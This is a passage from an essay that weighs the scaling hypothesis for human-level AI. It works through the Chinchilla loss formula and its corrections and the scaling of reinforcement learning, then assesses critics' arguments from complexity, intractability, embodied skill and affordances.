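- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.
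- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training it for a limited time on limited data.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The last two terms of the formula make up the *reducible loss*, the part that a bigger model and more data can remove.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so 100 times the compute allows ten times as many of each. The table starts with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and shows two successive 100-fold increases in compute.

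| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 times | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens. With 100 times the compute, that number falls to 6.1. No amount of compute could bring it below 5.4.

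Hoffmann and colleagues tested the approach by training Chinchilla. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The team predicted that, with about the same compute, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times the data would do better, and Chinchilla did. The smallest compute budgets in their experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so the prediction held over a wide range of compute.

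It also overturned earlier advice. In their 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that a single ratio works at every scale because α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio hardly depends on the compute budget.

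The constants themselves needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted them badly. It also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, when Chinchilla itself had used 20. Part of the trouble was rounding, since β should have been 0.2849 instead of 0.28. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as the original team confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained new constants:

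L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With the corrected constants, 100 times the compute cuts Chinchilla's reducible loss by slightly more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069, but there is less to remove than under the original constants. The two formulas give Chinchilla nearly the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.97, but different floors. The original constants predict a loss of 1.81 after a hundredfold increase in compute, while the corrected ones imply that no model of this kind could go below 1.82. That difference is small, and the corrected floor is itself uncertain by about 0.03 either way. Still, it shows that two formulas can agree on models already trained and differ on how much further the loss can fall.

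The method is generally weakest when extrapolating. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) repeated the exercise while holding back the largest models, and found that the formula's predictions got worse the more the held-back models exceeded the fitted ones in compute. Forecasting human-level ability from a scaling law requires extrapolating much further.

### From lower loss to greater ability

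Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss wouldn't be enough to predict its abilities. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most tokens are easy to predict. With the published constants, Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.06 in total loss. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher. The formula gives no reason to expect a difference of seven points rather than one or twenty.

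In Gwern's account, a language model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. This quickly reduces its prediction error. After that, it has to learn things that rarely affect the next word. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", a model that picks "he" or "she" at random will be wrong half the time. Any reader would notice, but Gwern estimates that fixing the fault would improve the model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, would improve it even less. People asked to guess the next character do better than GPT-3 did, and on this account the abilities behind that small difference make up most of what we call intelligence.

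With enough data, a network can predict text more compactly by using a general method than by memorising. For example, it could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but text from across the internet contains far more sums than that. The argument relies on the same preference for short explanations that Legg and Hutter built into their measure of intelligence.

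Gwern is careful not to treat this as a proof. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to be intelligent, but training may never produce one. The model might need more text than exists, or use all its capacity on surface facts. Gwern compares the idea with AIXI, which also works only in theory. He bases his case on what GPT-3 did, and concedes that nobody had made quantitative predictions of when such abilities would appear.

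One reason they are hard to predict is that many tasks require getting several steps right in a row. Suppose each problem takes ten steps, and a smaller model gets each step right 80% of the time while a larger one does so 95% of the time. The smaller model solves about 11% of the problems (0.8^10) and the larger one about 60% (0.95^10). Steady progress can therefore look like a jump, as Schaeffer argued. *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against* adds that each task has its own threshold. A developer who knows the next model's loss still has to test the model to find out which thresholds it has crossed.

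### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, or to let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, notice its mistakes and change its approach when one wasn't working. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose steadily as either use of compute increased.

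OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a plot shows *log-linear* gains, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic also sees log-linear gains, both on mathematics contests and on a wide variety of other tasks.

The simplest way to use more compute at run time is to make many attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74% on AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. A version with extra training in programming scored 213 points at an international programming olympiad when it could submit 50 programs per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. This is Sutton's other method, search, applied to language models.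 It works best when there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

The different uses of compute also interact. Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies scaling, points out in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that a larger model may need so many fewer tokens to reach a good answer that it costs less to run than a small one. Other developers instead train small models on much more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. This is a poor way to minimise loss for a given training budget, but the resulting model is cheap to use.

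In the same interview, Patel remarked that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. In fact Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published one four months earlier, after experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. It has an upper limit:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B here are not the constants in the formula for loss. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it predicted the second half closely.

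A curve with a ceiling can look log-linear for a long time. In this invented example, R₀ is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6, and B and C_mid are both 1.

| Compute | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a ceiling | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Log-linear gains | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Someone who saw only the first three results could not tell which pattern they followed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had this problem because their runs were too short to pin down a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both patterns by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two training runs and then continuing to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction,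 while the one that also practised programming levelled off. Both patterns predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

The log-linear gains that companies report are real, but they don't show that the gains will continue. Reaching a ceiling wouldn't necessarily end them either. Khatri and colleagues found that different training methods have different ceilings, and that computing a network's final layer more precisely was enough to raise one from 0.52 to 0.61. Defenders of scaling can welcome this result, but it means that progress depends partly on the sort of technical cleverness that Amodei plays down in his hypothesis.

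It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, pre-training sets the limit. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's solutions before and after training on mathematics, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. The original model might have produced some of those strategies in a larger sample, so this is only suggestive. When the researchers allowed 1,024 attempts, the trained model often solved fewer mathematics problems than the original. On one planning task that was very hard for the original, it solved more, 51% against 34%. The models were fairly small and the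 training runs short, and neither explanation fits all the results.

### The argument as a whole

Put together, the case for the scaling hypothesis has four premises.

1. More compute has brought smooth and fairly predictable improvement over many orders of magnitude.
2. As models improved, they acquired skills that nobody had designed in.
3. People have repeatedly predicted that progress would hit a wall, and models have got past the walls.
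4. Developers have the resources to continue for several more orders of magnitude.

Therefore, known methods will probably reach human-level ability.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. It also depends on a rarely stated assumption that developers can afford enough compute to reach human-level ability. The loss formula cannot establish this, because it doesn't specify which loss corresponds to human-level ability.

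The first premise is well supported for loss but less so for reinforcement learning, where the public evidence covers a much shorter range. The second is hard to deny after GPT-3, but it also counts against the claim, because if nobody can predict which skills will appear, the missing ones may not.

Gwern's experience is good evidence for the third, because Gwern had expected the curves to start bending before models reached 100 billion parameters, and they didn't. In a follow-up two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that many people had dismissed GPT-3 as a colossal waste of compute for moderate gains on benchmarks. A sceptic's essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger GPT models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast has proved poor for language models,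 although o1 owed its reasoning to reinforcement learning and not to size alone. This record should make people slower to predict the next limit, but it doesn't rule one out, since it would look the same if there were a limit that nobody had reached yet.

Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, which was expensive for academic research but trivial for a government. According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, though he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Developers initially used little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for it as for pre-training on one prominent model, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. Data may run short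 sooner than money. The first hundredfold increase in compute over Chinchilla requires 14 trillion tokens, fewer than the small Llama 3 model used, and the second requires 140 trillion.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summed up the optimistic view in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If that is right, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion buys the same improvement as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Altman still thinks this is a good bargain because, he says, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and each equal step in intelligence is worth far more to society than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord, among others, has tried to work out what the steps would cost.

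Altman's rule is less precise than a scaling law because nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence. It also doesn't follow from the formula for loss. In the worked example, the first hundredfold increase in compute reduces loss by 0.123 and the second by only 0.062. For both increases to add the same amount of intelligence, each unit of loss removed in the second would have to add about twice as much as in the first. This is close to Gwern's argument that the last improvements in prediction require the most thought. The idea is plausible, and the optimistic view relies heavily on it, but nobody has measured it.

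Amodei gives a 90% chance that within ten years there will be what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center". In 2019, when he first saw language models scale, he thought the chances were about even. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to events unrelated to learning, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories where most advanced chips are made. He runs a company whose value depends on the forecast, which is a reason to examine his grounds for it as well as the number.

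The rest of his doubt concerns tasks whose results nobody can easily check, so training on them has no automatic reward. His examples are planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. He is almost certain there is a reliable path to these as well, because he already sees models apply what they learn on checkable tasks to other kinds of tasks. He expects reinforcement learning to repeat the history of GPT-1 and GPT-2, moving from narrow practice on contest mathematics to broad practice and then to general skill. Patel objected that people do not seem to divide tasks this way, and that they get better at things whether or not anyone can verify the result.

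Public experiments on such transfer have had mixed results. After Cheng and colleagues trained two models from different families on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped with programming but did not produce a general improvement. Amodei could fairly reply that two subjects are still narrow training, as fiction was for GPT-1. His forecast depends on what happens when the training covers hundreds of subjects, including some in which experts disagree about what makes a good answer.

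## The case that human intelligence cannot be computed in practice

Amodei assumes in his forecast that some setting of a network's parameters would let it do intellectual work as well as a person, and that training can find that setting. Several critics argue that nobody could obtain a program that matches the brain, either by writing one or by training a machine on examples of what people do. Most of them accept that the brain is a physical system, and some accept that it computes.

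### Complex systems and ergodicity

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They restated the argument in October 2026 and answered some objections. The argument has three premises.

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
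2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.

Therefore, no computer can reproduce intelligent human behaviour, however fast it is.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex, and a few equations describe how it runs. Landgrebe and Smith's favourite example of a complex system is conversation, in which each remark can change both the context and what the speakers are trying to do.

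The formal part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means:

lim (1/T) ∫ X(t) dt = E[X], as T grows without limit

The left side is the average over time in a single case, and E[X] is the average over all cases. An idealised bottle of water at rest is ergodic, because each molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle.

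Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But anyone who plays long enough will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

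Suppose every player starts with $100. After two rounds there are four equally likely results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players out of four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few players with enormous winnings pull the average up to about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

Learning theory guarantees that a model with a low average error in training will also have a low average error on later examples, but only if both sets of examples come from the same fixed distribution, meaning the same kinds of case with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always contain cases that the training distribution did not cover. If they are right, a low error in training does not guarantee a low error on later examples.

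The gamble illustrates what "non-ergodic" means, but it doesn't support Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, because it is easy to model. Someone who recorded a few hundred rounds could work out both factors and their probabilities, then predict the crowd's growing average and the typical player's ruin. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems.

A process can also be non-ergodic even if its future doesn't differ from its past in any way that matters to a learner. For example, half the coins in a bag might land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. If someone draws one coin and tosses it forever, the long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, but the average over all the coins is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. But twenty tosses are nearly always enough to tell which kind of coin it is. Learning is hard when the rules themselves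 change, and even then, the lack of a guaranteed success is far from making failure certain.

People have to cope with changing rules too. Nobody's childhood contains a fair sample of the situations they will meet as an adult. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But they are materialists, so they must think some physical process in the brain does this. One plausible account is that the brain relies on regularities that persist while others change, such as that dropped objects fall and that people want to be liked. A machine could learn those regularities as well. If the brain manages without them, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain how, and why no machine could do the same.

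Landgrebe and Smith's claim that an algorithm carries out a model also needs care, because a model of a task is not a model of the person who does it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that conversation, unlike chess, has no rules apart from what people do. The distinction is fair, but they also describe language models as partial models of a complex system, good enough to produce mostly correct syntax. Once they allow partial models, they need to show where improvement must stop, and non-ergodicity does not show this.

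They give three replies to Deutsch's principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. First, nobody has proved it. Second, simulating a brain would require the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, the equation that governs them, and a description of everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. Third, even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

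The point about particles is convincing against anyone who hopes to copy a particular person atom by atom. But the argument from physics uses Deutsch's principle only to show that a suitable program exists, and training searches for such a program without measuring anyone's brain. The last reply also applies to a living person, who follows only one course of events and can't predict an open environment. A simulation that coped with life as well as that person would be just as intelligent.

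Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal instead to the *universal approximation theorem*. According to this theorem, a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but correctly point out that it does not show that training will find the right parameters, and that it covers only a fixed function and a bounded range, while people keep encountering new kinds of input. The dispute is therefore about what training can find, and experiments can help settle it.

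Landgrebe and Smith predict that if testers keep renewing their tests with material held back from training, models will fail on sequences of tokens that were absent from their training data. They acknowledge that models make measurable, though more modest, progress on tests built from material that appeared after training ended. This progress is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the prediction, and so is the performance of OpenAI's o1 at the programming olympiad, since the solutions it had to write were new sequences.

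### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human cognition is a kind of computation but argue that nobody could feasibly learn the program from data. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they support their claim with a proof, which is harder to dismiss than an appeal to complexity.

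Their thought experiment concerns an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D of situations paired with what people might do in them. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. A suitable program certainly exists. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

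Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n binary digits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is a small margin. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Ingenia only has to do slightly better than a random guess, which is right 1% of the time if ten behaviours out of a thousand are human-like. The search may sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues still conclude that the problem is *intractable*, meaning that the time any method needs grows too quickly to be practical as situations become more complex.

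The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given strings of digits, each string labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the labelled strings and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, there would very probably be no perfect program. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so it cannot exist.

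Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations however impressive it seems. They add that dividing the work won't help. If engineers could quickly model each human capacity and quickly join the models, they could quickly model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

Guerzhoy argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is mistaken because it changes the meaning of D. In their description of Ingenia's task, D stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast program can generate, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The same proof would show that no machine could learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a trivial task because the data have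 a simple structure. Human behaviour has structure too. For instance, a record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess.

The proof might still work if some part of human behaviour were unlearnable. People with pen and paper can carry out many algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble their input like a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include people's intermediate steps, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If the data leave them out, the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. Nobody could learn to predict messages a person had encrypted with a secret random key, but that would not be a failure of intelligence.

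Because the bar is so low, there is already some evidence on whether human behaviour is learnable. Writing is human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance. Even Chinchilla narrowed the next token down to the equivalent of about seven choices, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations and expect failure as complexity grows, so this doesn't refute them outright. But they also apply the theorem to language alone, and language models have tended to get better at predicting more varied text.

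Their advice to test an AI more critically if it seems very human-like is sensible for psychologists. Van Rooij and Guest have since warned, according to Radboud University, that psychologists make a very risky choice when they use AI systems to replace human thinking in research. But as a response to contrary evidence, the advice could protect the theory from any result. A machine could also behave quite unlike a person and still do the same work as well or better, so proving that machines can't imitate people would not prove that they can't match human performance.

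### Skill and relevance

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had misunderstood human skill. He thought everyday intelligence was mostly know-how, which people do not store as facts and rules. A learner may change gear at a speed set by an instructor, but an experienced driver does it by feel and could not state a rule that covered every hill, icy road and struggling engine. Adding exceptions doesn't help much, because the exceptions have exceptions. Someone also has to judge which rule applies, and a rule for that would raise the same problem.

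Dreyfus expected programs made of explicit rules to stall outside narrow, well-defined domains, and he was largely right. Researchers spent decades writing rules for common sense, but the leading systems of the 2020s learn from examples instead. However, the argument about exceptions applies only to machines that run on hand-written rules, which neural networks don't use.

When Dreyfus reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he added an introduction that discussed neural networks. He doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and had something like a human body. This prediction has held up less well. Language models have no bodies, yet they can answer ordinary questions about why ice cream melts or why a guest might be offended, which Dreyfus's account gave little reason to expect.

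Chess shows where the argument goes too far. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. Chess programs won by searching huge numbers of positions, which is not how masters play. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess but wrong about what that implied for machines.

The question is more open for physical skill. In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith make an argument close to Dreyfus's. They hold that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and supports all other thinking, and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Text does record very little of what a carpenter's hands do, but a robot can produce its own data by trying things and observing the results. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that this could never be enough.

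Fodor turned the worry about relevance into one about computing time. When someone moves a cup, the coffee moves with it but the colour of the walls does not change. The *frame problem* is how a thinker can update the right beliefs without checking every one of them. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that the exact problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims people always solve it exactly. If people get by with good guesses, a machine may be able to as well.

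Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that true general intelligence is out of reach for AI research as long as it relies on algorithms. Their argument is based on *affordances*, the things that an object or a place allows a creature to do. An engine block, for example, can hold down papers, serve as the chassis of a tractor or crack open a coconut. They argue that nobody could list all such uses in advance, so no algorithm can deal with them. Organisms nevertheless discover new uses, and Roli and colleagues conclude that only organisms can.

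The argument is weakest where it infers that no algorithm can find new uses for an object because nobody can list them all. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a program can write one that nobody has written before. To find a new use for a screwdriver, a machine needs information about the tool, such as that it is long, thin and hard, and a way to predict what would happen if someone wedged it under a window. It can do this without a complete list of uses.

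Some researchers describe affordances in computational terms. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) treats them as parts of a predictive model that an animal uses to compare the likely results of actions it can take now and actions it could make possible later. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) separates the uses an object has from the uses a creature infers from its limited senses. For example, a chair is fit to sit on even if no one notices. On this account, the creature picks the action with the highest predicted utility and the highest confidence. These proposals show how finding a use for an object could be a computation, but they don't show that any machine does it as well as an animal.

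Roli and colleagues also say that a machine's actions do not come from a history built into its internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that this sounds like an obscure way of saying "memory", which a language model has in its trained parameters and the text it is working on. The objection is a little hasty, because an organism also builds and repairs itself, which a language model does not. But Roli and colleagues need a reason to think that self-repair is necessary for finding new uses, rather than just a trait shared by all the creatures known to find them.

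Their prediction has held up poorly for uses that can be described in words. In 2023 the psychologists Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked chatbots and 256 people for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat them. Suggesting a use is easier than carrying it out, and some of the suggestions may have come from the training data, but nobody gave the chatbots a list of uses to choose from.

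In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) denied that artificial agents are, or will become, proper agents. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he discussed his argument that people cannot seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time. If he is right, the surgeon in Chalmers's thought experiment would fail before replacing the last neuron. Jaeger's position is at least consistent, but it requires living tissue to do something relevant to intelligence that no chip could do, and biologists would have to find out what that is.

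### Constraints at several levels

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes a more moderate argument. It does not rule out general intelligence in machines, but argues that more compute alone cannot produce it. Its main premises are that general intelligence has to meet many separate requirements and that these belong to different levels of description, so meeting one does not bring a machine closer to meeting the others.

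Bakshi lists 23 requirements and examines six in detail:

- *symbol grounding*, the connection between words and the things they stand for
- *causal reasoning*, including reasoning about what would happen if someone intervened
- *embodiment*, the shaping of thought by a body
- *cultural transmission*, the passing of knowledge between generations
- *institutional intelligence*, the ability to take part in systems such as law
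- *incentive compatibility*, the ability to deal with agents who have their own aims and private information

The claim about levels comes from Fodor's work on the sciences. Money can be metal, paper or an entry in a bank's records, so economists cannot translate a law about money into a neat law of physics. Bakshi argues that the requirements for intelligence likewise cannot be reduced to one another. For example, an agent might understand causes perfectly and still not know how to take part in a court case.

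This is not enough to support Bakshi's conclusion. Two quite different abilities can improve for the same reason, just as going to school improves both arithmetic and spelling. The case for scaling requires only that broad training with enough compute improves both causal and legal reasoning, even if they are different abilities.

Unlike many critics, Bakshi says what would count as being wrong. The table gives the five predictions in simplified form.

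| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Progress in symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning | The two sets of scores have a correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within a year |
| Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence will vary together more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning is as closely linked to cultural transmission as institutional intelligence is |
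| No single advance will bring proportional gains in both physical tasks and formal reasoning within one generation of models | One model makes gains on both, within a factor of two of each other, without special training for either |
| Training that rewards incentive compatibility will improve coordination between agents | A comparable model without such training coordinates just as well |
| No single innovation will bring gains on several requirements at once | One innovation brings significant gains on at least three requirements at two or more levels |

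These commitments are useful, but some test the theory poorly. If larger models improve at everything, their scores on grounding and causal reasoning will rise together, even if the two abilities are entirely distinct. Bakshi warns about a related problem, that models share training data and designs, and asks for comparisons between model families. But families also differ in how much compute they use, so the scores could still rise together for the same reason. If the prediction about coordination came true, it would not count against scaling, since practice at a skill is expected to improve it.

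The prediction about single innovations bears most directly on the scaling hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that large-scale pre-training had already refuted the prediction, because one method improved performance in law, programming and many other subjects. Bakshi could reply that doing well on law exams is not the same as taking part in legal institutions. Who is right depends on which tests are used, and some of Bakshi's suggested tests are loose. For example, Bakshi proposes measuring cultural transmission by how well a model picks up tasks in new domains from a few examples, which GPT-3 could already do to some extent in 2020.

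Bakshi's main evidence comes from two versions of a puzzle test called ARC-AGI. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the original version, using a great deal of compute. The organisers released a harder version in March 2025, on which models of the same kind scored between single digits and about 20%. The best entry in that year's competition scored around 24%. The drop suggests that o3's ability was narrower than its first score implied. But both versions consist of abstract puzzles, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between levels, such as from reasoning to bodily skill. Bakshi also gives no figures for later models.

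Bakshi acknowledges that because humans are the only known example of general intelligence, it is hard to tell which traits any intelligent system would need and which humans merely happen to have. Bakshi thinks the case for necessity is stronger for causal reasoning and symbol grounding than for embodiment and social intelligence.

### Impossible in principle or out of reach

Some of these critics deny that a suitable program could exist, while others think one might exist but doubt that anyone could find it.

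| | Could a suitable program exist? | Could anyone obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | They do not rule it out, since they do not call a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known | No, never |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Yes | Not by learning from data in a feasible time |
| Dreyfus | Not as a set of explicit rules; the argument leaves a simulation of the brain's physics open | Doubtful for a network without human needs and a human-like body |
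| Roli and colleagues | No, because no algorithm can find new uses as organisms do | No |
| Bakshi | Possibly | Not by scaling or any other single advance |

Only Roli and colleagues deny outright that computation could ever be enough for the abilities that make up general intelligence. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, also reject computation in principle, but as an account of consciousness rather than ability. They argue that a computation is a description an observer applies to a physical system, whereas consciousness depends on the system's own physical organisation, including its metabolism.

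Guerzhoy similarly finds that many critics' arguments that seem to show a language model could never represent something are actually claims that it could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Such claims are difficult to prove, and most also depend on the widely held but unproven belief that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

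Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable for any computer, and P ≠ NP, then their appearance would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident. A simpler conclusion is that the problem was never intractable. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so its success does not show whether developers can repeat it with the compute and data available to them.

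## The case that computation is enough but scaling is the wrong route

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts and learns a language from a few tens of millions of words. If the brain computes, then some computation can learn with that little energy and data. The AI researchers Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and François Chollet think the industry should be looking for it instead of enlarging language models. They disagree with Amodei about method, but both sides expect machines to match people eventually. Each of the four has helped to found a company that is pursuing an alternative, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, as Amodei does.

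### What the four think is missing

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Sutton adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so he accepts the computational view. He objects that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, when it ought to learn what will happen if it acts. A squirrel that misjudges a branch finds out at once and jumps differently next time, but a language model's parameters don't change when a user's answer differs from what it predicted. Sutton also denies that predicting the next token is a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect which token comes next.

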